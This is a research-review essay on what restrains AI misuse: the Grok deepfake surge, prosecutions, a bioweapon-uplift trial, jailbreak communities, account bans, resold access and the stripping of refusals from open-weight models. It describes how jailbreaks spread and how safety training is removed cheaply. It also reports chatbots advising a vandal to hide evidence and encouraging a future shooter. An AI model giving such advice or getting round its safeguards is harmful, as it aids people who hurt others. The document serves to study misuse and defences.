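The number of sexualised images was very large by any definition, but the estimates differ, mainly because they counted different things. The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 images, included men and children, and used a broad definition that counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

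These figures count images, and one person can request hundreds, so they don't show that people abandoned restraint as soon as misuse became easy. Effort also wasn't the only thing that changed. The editing feature already existed before Musk's post, but the surge came after it. By then, the platform's owner had treated the feature as a joke, and users could watch thousands of others using it. People usually behave better when others can see them, but here visibility probably weakened restraint by making the behaviour look normal.

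On 8 January, X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply, which is more direct evidence that small obstacles matter. The following week, X said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. The subscription fee is small compared with the harm a victim suffers, but it put off a lot of people. Some may have minded the fee less than having their payment details attached to the request.

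Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok, including 50,041 usable ones in which it made an image. They looked for conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. An AI model flagged likely cases, and a person checked every one. They confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

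That is far below the January figures, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if it had both an explicit request and a sexualised result. They included only requests that Grok fulfilled, so their figures reflect its safeguards as well as its users' behaviour.

The confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those in the sample who asked for images. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. So the abuse came from a few very persistent people and a much larger number who apparently did it on a whim. Making abuse take more effort or reminding users of the harm might stop many of the casual users, but probably not the nine most active.

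Many requests were also indirect. Users asked Grok to change an outfit, open a button, alter a pose or make a fabric more transparent, and three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Each request can seem trivial by itself. This resembles the dial in the die-roll experiments, because a user can get a sexual image of a stranger without explicitly asking for one. Nobody has tested whether the indirect wording eases users' consciences or whether they use it only to get past the filters.

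### Fear of punishment

Courts have begun to punish people who use AI to commit crimes. In April 2026, an Ohio man, James Strahler, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. He had used more than 100 AI models on his phone to create over 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His crimes also included real images and threats of violence, so the sentence doesn't show what someone would get for making deepfakes alone.

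In other cases, people used AI to help commit older kinds of crime. Agbo (2026), in *23-year-old man jailed 121 months for bank robbery planned with ChatGPT*, describes a Nebraska man who used ChatGPT to prepare an armed robbery. A Florida man used voice- or likeness-cloning software to pose as a popular online streamer and trick the creators of a cryptocurrency into paying about $260,000 for a fake endorsement. Phillips (2026), in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*, reports that a federal judge sent him to prison in November.

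How much a penalty deters would-be offenders depends on their chance of getting it. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does, and that there is little evidence that making long sentences longer helps. A 15% chance of one year in prison should therefore deter more people than a 1% chance of 15 years, even though both average 0.15 years. So the main issue is whether AI makes offenders easier or harder to catch.

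Hosted chatbots can make planned crimes easier to detect because they keep records. In 2026, a Florida court sentenced a former financial analyst to eight years' probation after he used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of his ex-girlfriend. He admitted charges including threats and cyberstalking, according to *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (CNN Chile, 2026). OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, according to *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026). No company could have alerted anyone if he had written his plans in a paper notebook.

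A student in Missouri who had damaged 17 vehicles asked ChatGPT what to do. It advised him to stay quiet and avoid leaving evidence, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). The conversation ended up in the police records, and he pleaded guilty. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating a misdeed to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating it to a person.

We can't tell from these cases how often offenders get away with it, because the ones who do don't appear in court reports. The records also exist only when a company runs the model, not when someone runs a downloaded copy. The experts Michigan Public consulted after Strahler's conviction warned that such cases were becoming harder to prosecute.

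The passage of the Take It Down Act gave researchers a chance to test whether a new penalty changes behaviour. The House of Representatives approved it on 28 April 2025, after the president had indicated he would sign it. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a key service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites that hosted such material from November 2024 to September 2025. They used trends in other kinds of pornography on the same sites to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown.

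Sexual deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimated level on all three, with more posts and requests and, in some cases, more new contributors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that for many users "awareness exists, but deterrence does not".

The study can't separate the effects of the law from those of the shutdown. Some of the growth may have come from MrDeepfakes users looking for a new site, which could have hidden a deterrent effect of the law. On one site, activity had begun to rise before either event. The study period ended about six months before the first conviction under the Act, so users had heard about the penalty but hadn't seen anyone receive it. The study also found no evidence that the sites were removing material. The result fits Nagin's conclusion well, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if arrests became common.

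Umbach and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their ten-country survey. Some people in countries with specific laws against sexual deepfakes still reported making them, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws were inadequate. That is weaker evidence, because theft also persists in every country despite laws against it. The useful comparison is with how many people would make these deepfakes without the law.

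Fear of punishment is also least effective at preventing the most harmful misuse. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate might stop if he thought the police would come, because he has a future to lose. Someone who plans to die in an attack, or doesn't care what happens afterwards, doesn't have that reason to stop.

### Skill and destructive motives

Many people trust the difficulty of causing the worst harms to prevent them, more than they trust conscience or the law. Amodei argues that few people have both the skill and the wish to kill thousands, but warns that AI could change this. A chatbot might guide an unskilled person through a complicated process over weeks or months, answering questions and fixing mistakes, as technical support staff do for someone with a faulty computer.

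Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million have the skill to cause a disaster and 100 have the desire. If skill and desire were unrelated, an average of 0.1 people would have both, so most such populations would contain nobody dangerous. If AI gave everyone the skill, all 100 people with the desire would have both, a thousand times as many. If skilled people are less likely than others to want destruction, as Amodei suspects, the starting number is lower and the proportional increase is larger. The calculation assumes that AI supplies all of the missing skill, which is the part of the argument that needs evidence.

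Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, without large facilities or rare materials. Amodei also mentions two exceptions to the rule that skilled people don't want to kill. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, appears to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Such people are hard to catch because they are capable, so giving their abilities to others might also make the police less of a deterrent.

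Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI models may have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making such a weapon.

The largest experiment on this question had a more reassuring result, at least for the models of that time. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block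 dangerous biology. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

The trial mainly tested whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Because every participant was trying to succeed, the trial measured difficulty separately from willingness, which court records and surveys can't do.

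AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Combining all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double).

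The trial was too small to settle whether AI was useful, because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial's range for a typical task includes Amodei's "doubling" but not his "tripling", though his figures come from different tests.

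The reasons people failed are a better guide to the future than the headline result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text can't. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

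Newer models may well do better on the first of these problems. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions. Users have also had more practice, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for the model to check. The difficulty of doing the work by hand may ease more slowly, but the researchers mention that augmented reality and automated laboratory equipment could make manual skill matter less. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are well over a year old.

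Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants never had to join the steps into one process, hide what they were doing, or produce anything dangerous. An attacker lacks more than knowledge. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Qi Haotian writes that AI tools for biology become most dangerous in combination with other failings, such as poor oversight of laboratories and easy access to materials across borders.

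Another reply to Amodei is that terrorists prefer simple, familiar weapons. Most attacks involve guns, knives, vehicles or homemade bombs, which are easier to get and more predictable than a disease. An attacker who wants to be sure of killing someone has little reason to spend months on an unfamiliar method that may fail. The offenders in the court cases above also kept to familiar crimes, using AI for robbery, fraud and threats. Even the 9/11 hijackers, whom Amodei cites as proof that some terrorists are patient, spent a long time preparing a plan that needed only small blades and flying lessons.

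This is a good reason to expect that most violent people will go on using ordinary weapons, but it is less convincing as a forecast for all of them. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, went to great trouble to obtain an unfamiliar weapon. Others may prefer simple methods because the alternatives have been hard, and habits can change quickly when a method becomes easy. For decades people could make fake nudes with photo-editing software, but few did until AI tools automated it.

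## Hosted chatbots: rule-breaking, jailbreak communities and banned accounts

Most people reach advanced AI through hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company running the chatbot can refuse a request, review the user's other conversations, close the account or call the police. These measures stop some people who would not have stopped themselves, but each still depends partly on what the user does next.

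### From a refusal to a police report

The first barrier to a harmful request is the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence, but to answer factual, historical and educational questions about violence. An attacker and a novelist can ask the same question, so the model has to rely largely on what the user tells it.

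Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put the same harmful requests to 27 models, most of them open-weight, varying only the user's stated purpose. The models helped with 17% of the requests when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, so refusals are less effective against people who hide their harmful intentions.

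A refusal also blocks only the request that triggered it. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. But the same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), and editing a report looks like ordinary office work.

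OpenAI scans for violations using automated tools such as classifiers, blocklists and software that compares uploads with known illegal images. Some dangers become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones, so the company also looks for patterns over time. What it can find depends on how much of a plan the user reveals.

Trained reviewers then look at the flagged accounts, which is hard because false alarms can far outnumber real threats. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and one in a million is planning an attack. A detector that flags 90% of the planners, and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else, would pick out 450 planners and about 500,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flagged person in a thousand would be dangerous. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company can't simply forward every alarm to the police.

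If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately, ban their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The company can't make the person give up any harmful plan, and it can't see what they do next unless they come back.

OpenAI contacts the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. A user can now meet its criteria without mentioning the target, method and timing of an attack. Nobody outside the company can tell how often it contacts the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* figures include 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, but not the number of users referred to the police over violence.

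### How many users push past a refusal

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can still try to get around the refusal. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 people in it used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 regular users whose answers were analysed, about a quarter (231 people) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to produce.

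The proportion is much higher among participants who remembered a chatbot refusing a request. There were only 351 of them, and 231, or about two-thirds, tried again at least once. Scaled up to the whole country, the survey implies that around 9% of UK adults, or roughly five million people, had done this by mid-2024.

Very few of those people can have been dangerous. Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking broadly as any attempt to overcome a refusal, so both rewording a question and pasting in an elaborate jailbreak from a forum would count. The participants' motives were also mostly innocent. Exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits was a motive for 129 of them, entertainment for 121, and getting specific information for 120, with many giving more than one reason. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

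The information-seekers are the hardest group to interpret, because the category would include both someone curious about a medicine and someone who wanted to poison a relative. Participants may also have left out things they were ashamed of. The data are from 2024. Many more people use chatbots now, and the models refuse different requests, so the proportion could have risen or fallen.

Still, the survey is useful evidence about norms. People who would never break into a building seem to feel little guilt about arguing with a chatbot, and Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often describe the behaviour better than "jailbreaking". That is reassuring about users' characters, but if millions of harmless people push past refusals for fun, companies can tell very little from a second attempt about who means harm. Safety at this stage depends on the refusal holding up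 and on most people not wanting anything seriously harmful.

### Jailbreak communities

Some people go much further than rewording a question, and they tend to work together on the chat platform Discord, the discussion site Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub. According to *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of the jailbreaks it collected first appeared on Discord, where moderation is light and members can try out ideas together in real time.

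The number of such groups is uncertain. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites a count of 131 "jailbreak communities", but in the original study, by Xinyue Shen and colleagues, these were clusters of similar jailbreaks, not groups of people. A few dedicated people can supply jailbreaks to a large audience. Over about a year from December 2022, Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

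For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski interviewed more than two dozen people who try to make language models misbehave. The interviewees mostly wanted to find the models' limits and had no wish to hurt anyone. Many were motivated by curiosity or fun, some worried about the technology's safety, and they relied heavily on one another for ideas. People with criminal aims are unlikely to volunteer for an interview, so the study can't show that they are rare, but it helps explain why skilled people spend so many unpaid hours on this work.

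JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, illustrates the norms about sharing jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, reconstructed its history from archived copies. Anyone could upload a jailbreak, which went on the site after a brief check. Members then voted on whether it worked, not on whether strangers should have it, and the most popular entries appeared at the top.

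This sorting matters because most of the jailbreaks people post don't work. *PrompTrend* tested jailbreaks against a range of models and found that those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. An unskilled user who picked one at random would usually fail, but would do much better if they could see which ones had worked for hundreds of other people.

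JailbreakChat collected "universal" jailbreaks, which work with many different harmful requests. Someone can write one without having any particular harm in mind, and others can use it without understanding why it works. This weakens the protection that Amodei hopes for when he suggests that the people able to cause great harm rarely want to, because a skilled hobbyist with no bad intentions can supply the ability to a stranger who has the motive.

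Individual members of jailbreak communities can do little to stop a jailbreak from spreading by keeping it to themselves, because anyone else who finds it can post it. This problem is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

Publishing jailbreaks does have one safety advantage, because companies can read the forums too. Piet and colleagues tested how well a company could keep up with new jailbreaks. They trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A detector retrained every week on its own judgements missed only about 0.3% over the whole period. This worked because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to older ones.

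The test used public jailbreaks and assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. A person who wants a jailbreak to last therefore has a good reason to keep it private. Sharing it openly gives more people access, but for a shorter time. Private jailbreaks may well be the bigger worry for rare, extreme harms, where a single success is enough.

### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The number of malicious users did not necessarily grow at the same rate, because one person can open hundreds of accounts. The total also includes bans for violating the company's commercial terms or its rules about which countries may use its models. It can therefore include a software developer in an unsupported country who only wants help with a website.

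The number of bans also rises when a company gets better at finding fake accounts, even if users behave as before. Some bans are mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about one appeal in ten but only 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher than 0.4%, because many people who lose an account unfairly probably don't appeal, but lower than one in ten, because those who do appeal are more likely to have a case.

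The number of bans also leaves out everyone the company failed to notice, such as a careful criminal whose requests look like ordinary programming. So we can't use it as either an upper or a lower limit on the size of the willing minority.

The companies' threat reports describe a much smaller set of accounts with clearer evidence of bad intent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the way of using it could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

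The score depends partly on the tool, so a more capable model can raise it even if the attackers are no more malicious. Guru and colleagues add that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

They found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the second half of the year, they also saw more people of low or middling skill using Claude during live break-ins, as well as to prepare for them. Such use was still unusual, and only 54 of the 832 had the model help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. But the increase is what we would expect if difficulty were ceasing to hold people back.

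Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year before. It warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". They show what the most capable offenders can do, but not how common such offenders are.

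OpenAI's reports show that a single company may see only a small part of an operation. In October 2026 it closed accounts that had helped a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America. The campaign ran a fake research centre, and local employees who apparently did not know who was behind it produced much of what it published, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Losing ChatGPT would have inconvenienced the centre, but it still had its staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders often combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different parts of the work.

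Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 AI tools. It links them to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers would surely have killed people without AI, so we can't attribute all of those deaths to it. But the count lags behind events, because cases tend to come to light only when they reach court, and it misses any plot in which nobody found the chat records.

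Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so thirty cases suggest that very few users both want to commit a terrorist attack and get far enough with AI for anyone to find out.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

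The best account of the ban is a letter to the Canadian government from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. They closed the account for breaking the usage policy, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for telling the police. According to Mother Jones (2026), the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to alert the police before company leaders decided against it.

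She had also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after the police had released her name. The company's detector had already flagged her, reviewers had agreed that something was wrong, and the company had banned her. None of this stopped her from using the chatbot, because a banned user can try to open another account.

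O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now report the June 2025 account to the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families (AP, 2026). Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the shooter from earlier contacts over her mental health. A report would have given them something new to act on, but they would still have had to decide what to do about a teenager who had not yet committed a violent crime.

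The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT have also drawn criticism. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes the chatbot as telling her that she could "still be twisted" as long as she was "clever about it". A reply like that is a failure of the model's training, and it occurs before anyone has to decide whether to ban the user or contact the police.

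The courts may now decide how much responsibility a company has to the people its users might hurt. Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits, and school staff and students filed another 30 in September 2026. The new suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police, which the company denies, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). British Columbia sued later that month over the failure to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

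If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a strong reason to report more users. That could save lives, but because real attackers are rare, it would also send the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Some users who feared being reported would probably stop confiding in hosted chatbots, and a few might switch to a model with its safeguards removed, running on their own computer, where nobody would notice warning signs.

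### Second accounts, resold access and stolen keys

Banning an account keeps its user out only if the provider can identify that person when they use another account. Professional offenders plan around this from the start. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who managed several ChatGPT accounts while developing malicious software. For someone like that, losing an account is an expected setback.

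Other people never open an account with the AI company and instead use a "relay", a service that passes its customers' requests on to American models, often at a steep discount. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found one offering $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The cheapest relay he tracked charged 97.8% less than the official price. Prices that low are hard to explain unless someone obtained the access dishonestly, and Lenhard traces much of the supply to merchants who deal in accounts in bulk.

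Many of the buyers are in China, where the leading American companies don't offer their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who serve these buyers illegally. An occupant of one Beijing office building told the news site The Information that six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and similar models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

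Most of these customers presumably want what other customers want, such as cheap help with programming. But resale weakens the enforcement that follows a refusal. The AI company sees only the reseller's account, which may carry requests from many unrelated people, so it is hard to spot a pattern in one person's behaviour. If the company bans the account, the reseller can move its customers to another one. The police would get at most the reseller's real name. The model's refusals and the filters still apply, but resale largely removes the threat of being caught, which is one reason people restrain themselves.

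Stolen access keys cause a similar problem. A key is a long password that lets a company's software send requests to a model, and the model's provider bills the company for them. In one of Anthropic's September cases, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole keys from businesses they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an automated hacking tool sold in criminal forums runs on stolen keys.

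Identity checks would make it harder for a banned user to sign up again under another name. They would do less to stop someone from using a stolen key, because the business that owns the key has already passed the check.

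## Downloaded models: what is left when safeguards can be removed

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the company that made it can't see their requests, usually doesn't know who they are, and has no accounts to ban. The only safeguard that necessarily comes with the download is the model's training to refuse, and anyone who has the parameters can undo that training.

### Why trained refusals don't last

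During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it acquires most of its core knowledge then. The developer then uses far fewer examples to train it to answer helpfully and to refuse harmful requests. This later training changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it, so a model that refuses to explain how a poison works may well still have the explanation in its parameters.

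The model's refusals are stored in the same parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, and anyone who has them can keep adjusting them until the model stops refusing. In Lessig's terms, a downloaded model still has its wall, but the user now owns it and can remove it.

Removing the refusals also costs little compared with building the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a review of this research, describes a team that undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. This may be one reason removing the refusals costs so little.

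In August 2026, researchers announced that they had defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), called these models "leading" and among the most popular. In the paper, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tried nine kinds of alteration on each model, with 40 trials of each kind to find the settings that worked best. They then scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was.

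An altered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the results would have been misleading, because a model that agrees to everything but gets most things wrong is little use to an attacker. When the researchers pursued harmful answers regardless of lost accuracy, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74.

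The sample was less varied than it sounds, because five of the 21 models were versions of a single model that other researchers had tried to harden against tampering. The models were also small, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so the sample included none of the largest open-weight models. But size doesn't seem to offer much protection. In early tests by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as the small ones, and other researchers have removed refusals from a trillion-parameter model.

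Some of the nine alterations, such as further training on ordinary data, were not meant to cause harm, but they also made the models more willing to help with it. This fits the accidental weakening that Özcan and colleagues describe.

### What ends at the download

Running a model privately also removes the chance that its maker will alert the police. If the Florida man OpenAI reported to the FBI had used a downloaded model, his plans might still have been on his computer, but the police would have needed some other reason to look there.

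The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that filters published alongside a model help only if the operator keeps them on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider what it could do after someone deliberately trains it for harm. Testing only the original version measures how the model behaves for users who do not modify it.

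Hosted models have serious weaknesses too. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when it tested two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The companies that host these models can fix the jailbreaks for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

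Computing power remains an obstacle, at least for the largest models, which need far more memory than a home computer has. But someone could run a leading model with its safeguards removed as an online service in a country that tolerates it. Tech Against Terrorism warns that this would give anyone with an account the abilities of a leading model without the refusals.

Services that sell access to safety-stripped models seem to have been rare in late 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that only one of the 529 models on a major service that sells access to many companies' models was safety-stripped that October. That figure doesn't cover private or criminal services, and it reflects commercial decisions, which could change if enough customers were willing to pay.

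### Tests of safety-stripped models

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had loosened their safeguards. By September 2025, 8,608 repositories (project pages that usually hold one model each) matched. The most common model size was about eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range gaming graphics card.

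He then put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The unmodified average would be about 14% without one poorly safeguarded model, which complied with 39%. For requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing message, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

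The alterations did little obvious damage, as only about 3% of the modified models' replies were empty or nonsensical. But the test measured whether answers were relevant, and a fluent, relevant answer can still be wrong, like the DNA sequences that misled novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

The 80% figure also covers more than dangerous help, because Sokhansanj included requests that would break Chinese rules on matters such as social stability. Someone who wants a model to discuss political topics a government has banned is not misusing it in the way a fraudster is, though both benefit from the removal of refusals.

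Larger modified models were no more compliant than smaller ones, but they may give more dangerous help when they comply. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared the dangerous biochemical and hacking abilities of models with their safeguards intact and with them removed, for models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The difference grew with model size. Two models that both agree to 80% of harmful requests may therefore have very different consequences.

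Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark covers a narrower and more serious kind of misuse. The organisation listed 152 ways someone could use AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they warned the user about the danger but still supplied the content.

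Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. This is a very small sample, but the result is close to what Sokhansanj found with a different set of requests.

Among unmodified models, openness was a poor predictor of safety. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Anthropic's Claude as the safest in the pilot. The researchers asked each question once and didn't try again after a refusal, so the results are better evidence about casual users than persistent ones. A persistent user of Falcon3 can rephrase the question and can also alter the model.

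Some open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, The Next Web reports. An attacker wouldn't need to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards to use it for such tasks.

### How fast the number is growing

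People often label a model whose safeguards have been removed "abliterated", a term for one way of removing refusals. In November 2026, over 9,000 models on Hugging Face had this word in their names, according to *Ghost Hunt* by Harabor, Ye and colleagues. The main counts of models with safeguards removed use different definitions.

| Date | What was counted on Hugging Face | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
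| 2024 | "Abliterated" models | About 600 | NPR |
| September 2025 | Language models matching a broad list of search words | 8,608 | Sokhansanj |
| May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 6,000 | NPR |
| July 2026 | Models with any of three tags for removed safeguards | Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |
| November 2026 | Models with "abliterated" in the name | Over 9,000 | Harabor and colleagues |

The number of models only appears to drop after September 2025, because Sokhansanj's search words included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which would pick up many models that the later counts left out. NPR's two figures are the best evidence of growth because they count the same thing. They show a tenfold increase in about two years.

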